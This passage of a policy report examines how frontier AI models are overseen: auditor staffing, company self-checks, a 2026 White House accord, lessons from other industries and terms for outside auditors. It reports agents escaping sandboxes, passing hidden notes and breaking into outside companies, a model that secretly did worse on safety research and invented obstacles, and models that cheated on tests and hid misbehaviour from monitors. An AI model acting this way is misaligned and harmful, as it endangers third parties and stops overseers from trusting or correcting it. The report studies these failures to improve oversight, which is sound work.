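| Cybersecurity of power grids | 11 | 14 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | 0.2 | fewer than 30 |

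AI's place in this table depends on how dangerous it is and how few companies dominate it. In the study, public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves when an industry is critical and concentrated. A few dozen officials could oversee private auditors if AI resembles credit ratings, but the government needs several hundred people, most of them technical specialists, if it resembles aviation.

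These ratios are less reliable than they look. For aircraft and medical devices, the researchers divided by industry sales. For nuclear plants and power grids, they divided by the much smaller market for cybersecurity in those sectors, which makes the ratio far higher. The nuclear row also contains an apparent error, since the study's figures of 36 people and $0.36 billion would give 100 auditors per billion dollars, not 67. It seems safer to set both cybersecurity rows aside. The aviation and medical device rows still give a range of 100 to 900 auditors per billion dollars, which is consistent with an estimate of "hundreds".

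Another weakness is that the method multiplies by revenue, so if the AI industry's sales double, the estimate doubles too, even if the same few companies release the same number of models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this and call their estimates rough first approximations. They also didn't measure how well the regulators in their sample do their jobs. Aviation's 1,822 auditors belong to the agency that approved the Boeing 737 MAX, so matching its staffing wouldn't guarantee good oversight.

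As a check, the researchers asked eleven specialists how many people it would take to audit a single model. Three worked for AI developers, three for regulators, three for non-profits and two for universities. For a strict regime one to three years ahead, the estimates were 10 to 100 people for a month for each of four demanding kinds of work: expert red teaming, drawing out dangerous tendencies, studying how people interact with the model, and studying its wider effects on society. Together that makes 40 to 400 months of work per model. An agency that examined one model a month this thoroughly would need 40 to 400 people for these tests alone. (Adding up the ends of the ranges exaggerates the spread a little.)

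The two methods therefore roughly agree, though neither is precise and both date from 2024. AI agents can now do some of the engineering for a test, which should reduce the number of people needed, but the models also have many more abilities to test.

CAISSI's present budget is far too small to employ the estimated number of staff. The study put the average salary of an American deep-learning engineer in 2024 at $150,000–$182,000. If CAISSI spent its whole $10 million on such salaries, it could employ between 55 and 67 people, with nothing left for computers. Salaries for 200 people would cost at least $30 million. The UK institute, with more than 100 technical staff, has reached the bottom of the range that aviation and medical devices suggest, although many of its people do research as well as testing.

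### Why agencies struggle to hire, and what has helped

Ordinary civil-service pay would be too low to attract most of the people an agency needs, so Britain adds a large technical allowance. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an August 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, lists the full pay scale. At the lowest listed level, the base salary is £39,850 and the allowance is £25,150–£35,150. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, which nearly doubles the pay. The employer's 29% pension contribution applies only to the base salary. The institute puts the post outside the normal pay framework for digital jobs in government.

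The AI Security Institute has loosened other rules too. According to its *Careers* page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. Interviewees don't have to answer in the rigid formats that the civil service often uses. Researchers get early access to frontier models and can publish their work. These things probably matter as much as money to someone who could earn more at a company. According to an older, undated page from the institute, it had just over 30 technical staff, so the approach has at least allowed it to grow more than threefold.

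Irving's own case suggests that important work that lacks resources can draw senior people into government. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explains that he took his first government job, after ten years in machine learning, because he saw coordination as that kind of work. He says people often asked him about the move because they were considering a similar one. He also found the bureaucracy easier to work with over time, because officials tend to give a team more freedom once it gets results by doing things differently. This helps an established agency but does little for a new one that has yet to produce results.

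Security clearance is harder to fix with money. The institute says the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten or more. (The August advertisement lists five years for one of the lower levels, so practice evidently varies.) Not every post needs vetting, but a researcher who has just arrived from a laboratory in San Francisco may have to wait years to see the most secret information about threats. The people who know most about frontier models are therefore often not the people allowed to read the intelligence files. An agency can put both on the same team, but those with clearance can't share everything they know with the rest.

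Government institutes also lose senior staff. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the UK institute's creators, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The interim director from GCHQ had replaced Oliver Ilott, and by late November 2026 the institute had two new directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Its careers page that month described Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. In October the institute was inviting expressions of interest from potential research directors. CAISSI has also lost staff and has had no permanent leader since the summer. An agency that depends on a few well-known researchers can lose a lot of its competence in a single year, though some turnover is healthy in a field that changes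 so fast, and Irving planned to keep advising the institute.

Secondments and contracts can get around some of this. The UK institute uses both, so a specialist can contribute without becoming a permanent civil servant. Stein and colleagues suggest that agencies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms, with contracts agreed in advance so that they can start quickly when several models arrive at once. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use would serve a similar purpose, and their buildings are already secure. But secondments are temporary, so someone on loan from a developer will go back to that developer, and most people would find that hard to forget.

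### Everyone hires from the same pool

Companies, agencies and independent evaluators all want the same few people, and those people move between them. The UK institute's *About* page presents it as a strength that its leaders and technical staff come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. Jade Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and the government made her the institute's vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

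Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the companies. METR took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to join METR. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

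People also move from government to industry. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI. Clifford had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked whether some conflicts of interest are too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. ARIA doesn't test models, but the same question applies to bodies that do.

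AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. This is largely true. People who have trained a frontier model know where to look for problems, and an evaluator that excluded them all would be independent but less competent. The alternatives Curi mentions show the difficulty. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack, but an evaluator needs more than one person. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. They have the skill and no wish to flatter each other, but they also have reason to exaggerate a rival's faults and copy its methods.

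Evaluators who hope to work for the companies they test may be a bigger worry than those who used to work there. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for METR brings knowledge and has already given up the job, but one who hopes Anthropic will hire them next year has a reason to be lenient now. An evaluator could require its staff to wait before joining a company they have tested, though a long wait would make the evaluator's own jobs less attractive. Disclosure is simpler. METR has committed to disclosing in its reports any conflict it hasn't been able to remove, so that readers can at least allow for it.

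Excluding staff with conflicts of interest is hard when so few people can do the work. If an evaluator bars everybody who used to work at the company being tested, or who has a spouse or close friend there, it may have nobody left who can do the test properly. A larger pool of evaluators would ease this, but extra money won't enlarge the pool straight away. If Congress trebled CAISI's budget and the centre hired its new staff from METR and the UK institute, the United States would have a stronger agency without adding to the world's supply of evaluators. Adding to it means training people from neighbouring fields, such as computer security, biology or nuclear plant inspection, and that takes longer than the few months between frontier models.

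## Companies checking themselves

Training enough new evaluators will take years, so developers' own staff will probably keep doing most of the checking for some time. Supporters of self-checks think this is desirable as well as unavoidable, because a developer sees a model first, knows it best, can test it throughout training, and loses money and reputation if it fails. These four claims are largely true, but each faces an objection that limits how far an outsider can rely on it.

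### The case for self-checks, premise by premise

A developer has a new model weeks or months before anyone outside the company, and some models are never released. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so an agency that tests models shortly before release would not have received it. If a model can do harm during training, only the developer's staff are in a position to stop it.

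People inside the company may also be the only ones who ever know about a worrying test result. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who want licensed outside verifiers to do the checking, point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public can't tell what a company has left out. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to report certain critical incidents to the state, but plenty of worrying test results fall outside it. A developer can omit those results from a system card without lying.

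The developer's knowledge of the model is most useful when something has gone wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched the reasoning that its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had written during earlier training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had increasingly tried to find hidden files and probe the limits of the tools during one training run, and the training had then reinforced this behavior. An outsider with access only to the finished model could hardly have found this out.

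But the people who know the model best also choose the tests and the thresholds. This matters even if nobody cheats. If there are five defensible thresholds and the team has a fair idea of the model's score, it also knows which of the five the model will probably pass. Writing the threshold down in advance helps, as does letting somebody else write it. Most developers have written thresholds down in advance, at least loosely, but kept the right to revise them.

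Testing throughout training lets a developer catch bad behaviour while it is still easy to correct, which was Taylor's argument for testing at every step. But a test result only helps if someone is willing to stop, and each pause delays the developer while its rivals carry on training. There is some evidence that developers will accept such delays. OpenAI delayed its Astra model after the summer's incidents, and Rugaber and colleagues report that it halted the rollout of a new model the day before the White House accord. However, politicians and journalists were watching closely at the time of both decisions, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do under less scrutiny.

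The last premise is about incentives. A company whose model causes a disaster can expect lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, but most of the harm would fall on other people. In an invented example, a delay would cost the developer $300 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, an expected saving of $1 billion for society. A developer that would pay for only a tenth of the damage would save an expected $100 million, less than the delay costs. To break even, it would have to bear 30% of the damage, or $30 billion, and no company can lose more than it is worth.

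Reputation doesn't fill the gap, because customers punish only the failures they hear about. Freedman and Hadfield add that outsiders have no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. A careful developer therefore gets little credit.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 mostly asks companies to check themselves better. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is two pages long, including a page of signatures. President Trump signed it, as did the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later lists of the signatories include SpaceX instead.

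The text sets out "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces almost in full. None of the layers had a deadline until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some.

| What the accord asks each company for | Deadline agreed in December | What still has no date |
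|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Having the controls fully working |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Team formed by 31 December 2026 | The team's first results |
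| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Finishing an audit |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems get fixed | A first meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027, which the companies "will aim" to hold | Fixing what the committee hears about |

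The dates come from the White House statement, as reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

Three of the four layers are self-checks. The fourth is the external auditor, which the next section covers. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they must have even minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess, and the companies will write those standards themselves. An auditor who starts in January may therefore have to judge a company against a document that the company is still drafting.

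The second layer could be more useful than it sounds. Large companies often have one group run a control and another check whether it works, because people who build a control tend to assume it works. But the checking team still works for the same managers, so the board committee is meant to hear from it directly. How well that works will depend on whether the "independent" directors are independent of the founders and large investors, and the accord doesn't define "independent".

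None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, tell the government what an audit found, or hold back a model that fails. The accord still says that the layers will together give customers and the public confidence in the technology. People who never see a result can base that confidence only on knowing that the procedure exists.

Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord says that it may at some point "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and it commits the companies to meet regularly to agree on better standards. But on the day of the signing, Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

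A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor.

Companies do have some reason to fear the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. In October its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of these leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to report breaches and hacks. This would be better than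 learning about them from the victims. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it isn't clear how it would enforce its warning.

Its members also answer to a president with close ties to the industry. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation makes a threat of unspecified consequences harder to believe, though it doesn't show that anyone will go easy on OpenAI.

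### Break-ins during the companies' own tests

The accord's line about models that hack other systems refers to incidents from shortly before it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had got into outside systems during the company's own tests.

OpenAI's case is the best documented. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden string. It reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. The models ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but could still install software through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Agents found that they could use Artifactory to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet.

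| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May to late May | Left notes for each other in Artifactory and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw both, but the leaders who later handled the incident didn't grasp what the notes meant |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the notes and let the test continue |
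| 4–8 July | Crashed Artifactory, then got back online after the repair | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and restarted the tests |
| 9–12 July | Broke into an application at Modal, a cloud company, and then into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 13–19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July; an alert reached OpenAI on 19 July |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two on 20 July and told the public the next day |

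The alert at OpenAI came ten days after the first break-in at another company, and the public disclosure came about eight weeks after the notes were first seen. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Most of this activity came from tasks that the models couldn't do. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the incident, 93% were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents had already worked out the hidden string from public code, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI ran the sandbox and used its own version of the grader, so it was as well placed as anyone to know how both worked.

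Ignorance of the model was only part of the failure. One team at OpenAI had seen the notes and the internet access in May, but the people who opened a security incident in July didn't understand their significance. OpenAI's chance of recognising this danger was low despite its expertise, because what some employees knew wasn't shared across the company. An internal team of the kind the accord requires might have combined what they knew.

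OpenAI did much better on disclosure. It went public a day after making the connection. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity but didn't mention the signs from May and June. It disclosed those in a technical report on 26 August, where it conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. METR and Redwood Research released their own investigation the same day. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but staying silent would have been risky, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was reconstructing it.

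OpenAI had also disclosed a smaller escape the day before its July announcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes a pre-release model that got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI paused the model.

Anthropic's case is stronger evidence of candour than OpenAI's, but weaker evidence that companies can detect incidents. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic went back through its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier because a contractor had mistakenly left a test environment online. The models stole data in one of the break-ins and planted malware in another. Freedman and Hadfield stress that nobody had detected the break-ins at the time. Anthropic therefore disclosed break-ins that it might well have kept to itself, and by September it had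 reported a fourth case. Meta disclosed its own testing incident in early August.

That three developers came forward within a few weeks is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic, at least, went looking because a competitor had found something. This is encouraging, since one honest disclosure can prompt others, but it also suggests that evidence of break-ins can sit in a company's records for months until someone has a reason to look.

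Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had kept quiet. That seems right about Anthropic's but too strong about the one at Hugging Face, where the victim found the intruder first. But relying on victims to detect intrusions requires them to be good at security. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, whereas a small business or a town hall might never have noticed.

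The companies did face some consequences. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Those inquiries began because the incidents were public, which gives other companies a reason to hesitate before publishing their own.

### Bad news that a company published about itself

In November 2026, OpenAI published a finding that no rival or victim had forced it to disclose. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks with different framings. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work appeared to be research on making models more capable, and about 10% when it appeared to be safety research.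 An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The result is worrying because the model acted secretly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find the exact cause.

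This is a very strong example in favor of self-checks. Employees noticed the problem in their everyday work, whereas an outside tester with a few weeks' access would probably have missed it. The company could also compare different stages of training. It then published the result, even though it made the company's own product and monitoring look bad.

The same result also makes future self-checks less reliable, because developers increasingly use their models to write and run safety tests. If a model quietly does worse work when it recognises a safety task, a clean result may partly reflect poor testing, and the people reading it may not know.

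Readers also can't judge how candid a company is from one embarrassing finding it published, because only the company knows how many bad findings it made in total. Disclosing three out of three would be admirable and disclosing three out of thirty would be alarming, but outsiders would see the same three disclosures in either case.

Reviews of what developers routinely publish are less flattering. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade seven companies on 33 indicators for its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons.

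Even these three companies often failed to connect their results to their conclusions. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), who tracked developers' safety practices, examined their reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model, which scored close to the top of the scale on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for serious danger, and didn't explain what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

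Those models are long obsolete, and the companies may have had good reasons that they didn't publish. Self-checks do sometimes lead a company to take burdensome precautions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. But the published reports were supposed to justify the companies' judgements about what their numbers meant, and readers usually had to take those judgements on trust.

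### Three other industries

Other dangerous industries have been checking themselves for decades, and there is data from some of them. Their experience is more useful than arguments about incentives, as long as we keep in mind how different they are from AI.

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt. For years, no outside party inspected members, and the association didn't expel those that ignored the codes.

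Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 using the toxic emissions that American law requires plants to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, which could simply mean that they had the most to fix, but members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that a company could join for the good name and leave the work to others, because the programme did not penalise companies that did so.

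A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), found an even worse result, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that membership reduced accidents by about 69%.

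A plausible explanation for these seemingly contradictory results is that self-checks work where the company would bear the harm itself. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly drifts off the site. If this is right, it would mean trusting AI developers more to keep their models' weights from being stolen than to keep a model from helping somebody attack a hospital.

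**Nuclear power.** The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 frightened the American nuclear industry into founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. INPO sends teams to inspect every plant about once every two years. The teams include engineers from other operators, so the inspectors know the work but don't report to the manager of the plant they inspect. INPO grades each plant and shows the grades to all the chief executives together. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account, but the public doesn't see the reports.

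In the early 1980s, a typical American plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2010 it typically had none, according to INPO's chief executive at the time, James Ellis. This evidence is much weaker than that from the chemical studies, because every plant belonged to INPO, which left no comparison group, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its oversight over the same years.

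*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) examines how peer pressure worked among US nuclear plant operators through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry, which gave each of them a reason to worry about the worst operator. But peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO complained about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees calls the commission the "gorilla in the closet" because its power to intervene backed up INPO's peer pressure.

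Government regulators can miss serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and teams from INPO, the industry's own safety body, had both missed it.

**Aircraft.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Regulators everywhere delegate some work, and the engineers who do it usually know more than the officials they stand in for. For the 737 MAX, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans and eventually 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.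 In both cases, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the simulator result, and none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

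Boeing is also the clearest test of the premise that companies are careful because failure is expensive. The crashes cost it around $20 billion, and regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. A stronger incentive would be hard to design, but while engineers were working on the aircraft, those costs were distant and uncertain, and the pressure to catch up with Airbus's rival model was immediate.

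| | Responsible Care, early years | INPO | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the checking | Each company | Engineers from elsewhere in the industry | Boeing employees acting for the regulator |
| What a bad result led to | Nothing much | Embarrassment before other chief executives, dearer insurance and sometimes a shutdown | The regulator could refuse approval, but often didn't hear the bad result |
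| Did the regulator have its own information? | Yes, on emissions | Yes, from its own inspectors | Too little |
| Outcome | More pollution than at similar plants, fewer accidents | Far fewer emergency shutdowns | 346 deaths |

Sanctions explain much of the difference between the chemical and nuclear programmes. Boeing's regulator, however, had all the power it needed, since it could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing's employees to tell it why it should. The presence of a regulator improves self-checks only if the regulator can learn about a problem without the company's help, as the nuclear commission did at Peach Bottom.

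Three cases are too few to show how much each feature matters. But competition for customers, which differs between nuclear power and AI, is probably more important than anything in the table. In INPO's early years, American electricity companies were mostly regional monopolies with regulated prices, so an operator didn't lose customers to its neighbour by explaining how it had fixed a valve or by closing a reactor for a month. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, so they have much more to lose from a pause or a candid conversation.

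The AI companies have the beginnings of something like INPO. They share an association, the Frontier Model Forum, and Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with them through it. After July, they may also feel somewhat exposed to one another's problems, since Anthropic searched its records because of what OpenAI's models had done. But the accord leaves out the parts of the nuclear system that put pressure on companies: inspectors from rival companies, grades that other chief executives see, and an insurer that charges more for a bad grade. No American agency can shut down a frontier model as the nuclear commission shut down Peach Bottom.

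## Outside auditors invited by the companies

Under the fourth layer of the White House accord, each company has agreed to hire an external auditor or evaluator by the end of December 2026. The main advantage of such an auditor over a self-check is that it has its own managers and reputation, so nobody at the developer can order it to change a finding. But an invited auditor has no legal right to see documents or delay a release. A company that dislikes the auditor's report can also decline to invite it back, which it could not do with an inspector who has legal powers.

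How independent an auditor is therefore depends on the terms of the invitation. Four questions cover most of them:

- Who chooses the auditor?
- Who pays?
- Who controls what the auditor can see?
- Who can edit or stop the report?

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. An auditor funded by donations may still need the company's permission to publish, while one paid by the company may be free to publish everything. In the earlier formula, access limits the chance that the auditor finds a danger, and control over the report limits the chance that the public hears about it. Both chances can fall when the company chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to look less hard and write more gently.

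### How much an auditor can see

An auditor that uses only the public version of a model needs nobody's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran in 2025 without the companies' involvement. Such an auditor is about as independent as possible, but it sees only the finished product. Auditors that want to see more need the company's cooperation, and they usually give up some independence to get it.

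At the next level of access, a company lets auditors test a model before its release, often along with a version that has its safeguards off. The company may also show them the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before answering. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), this text helped outside assessors find cases of models scheming or underperforming on purpose that they might otherwise have missed.

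When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had all of this and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. The model cheated so often on METR's tests that METR didn't consider any of its measurements of the model's ability robust. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved and hid it. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, but warned that a later model that seemed to behave better might only have learned to evade the monitors. An evaluator who tests a finished model can't tell whether this has happened, and METR concluded that finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

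Training records are part of what METR meant. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later agreement that gives METR samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and tests, and records from the systems that monitored it. With these, an auditor has some chance of seeing whether a bad behavior disappeared during training or only became harder to spot.

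Records are hard to interpret without the people who made them. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, it asked staff follow-up questions in writing and on calls. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, which no test of a model could have revealed.

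Embedded evaluators have the deepest access so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that this arrangement is attractive because evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it, and talk to the employees who make them.

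Working inside the company may slightly distort what an evaluator sees, however. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is, and that they tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person. An embedded evaluator would be wise to run some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

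This kind of access partly determines where an audit falls on the four-level scale of Brundage and colleagues. At the first level, the auditor can speak mainly about one system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at the company as a whole. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol seems to belong on the first level. Its later work inside Anthropic comes closer to the second, at least on the one subject it studied. The fourth level, where an auditor could rule out serious deception, is still far away, since even a real employee can't be sure of knowing what the management is hiding. (The scale's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the auditors helped to write the standard for their own work.)

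### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who chose the auditor | Who pays | What the company opened up | Who can edit or stop the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI and METR agreed to work together | METR takes no payment, but accepts free access and tokens | The final model, a version without safeguards, raw reasoning, answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve the post |
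| METR's Frontier Risk Report, February–March 2026 | METR ran the exercise; Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each chose to take part | As above | Each company's most capable internal models, raw reasoning, private information about how staff used and monitored AI | No company could veto the report, but each could redact its private information or leave without anyone announcing it |
| METR inside Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic | As above | Employee-like access, internal data, interviews | Anthropic can redact private information; METR can say that it did, and whether this mattered |
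| Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI has a policy of offering payment to all its assessors; METR declines | Some internal resources, depending on the assessment | In Apollo's case, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

In every row, the company decides whether to let the auditor in and what to show it. The rows differ mainly in the last column.

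OpenAI's older terms gave it a great deal of control over what assessors could disclose. The contract excerpts it published in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work. They also make the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor who had accepted bad terms couldn't have told readers about them. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on the result.

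METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR says there was an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for secrets, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on private information. METR disclosed these terms in the report and told readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight, but readers would not have seen that disclosure if OpenAI had blocked the report.

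METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had better terms, even though METR agreed them with the companies some months earlier. METR assessed whether AI agents inside four developers could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, and none of the four had the right to approve the public report. However, each company could leave any time before it approved the use of its private information, and METR promised not to reveal that it had left. The report would therefore have looked the same if a fifth company had joined and then left after a bad result.

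METR also acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It objected only to redactions that seemed especially important, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This is understandable, but comparisons give careful developers credit and embarrass careless ones, as INPO's grades do in the nuclear industry.

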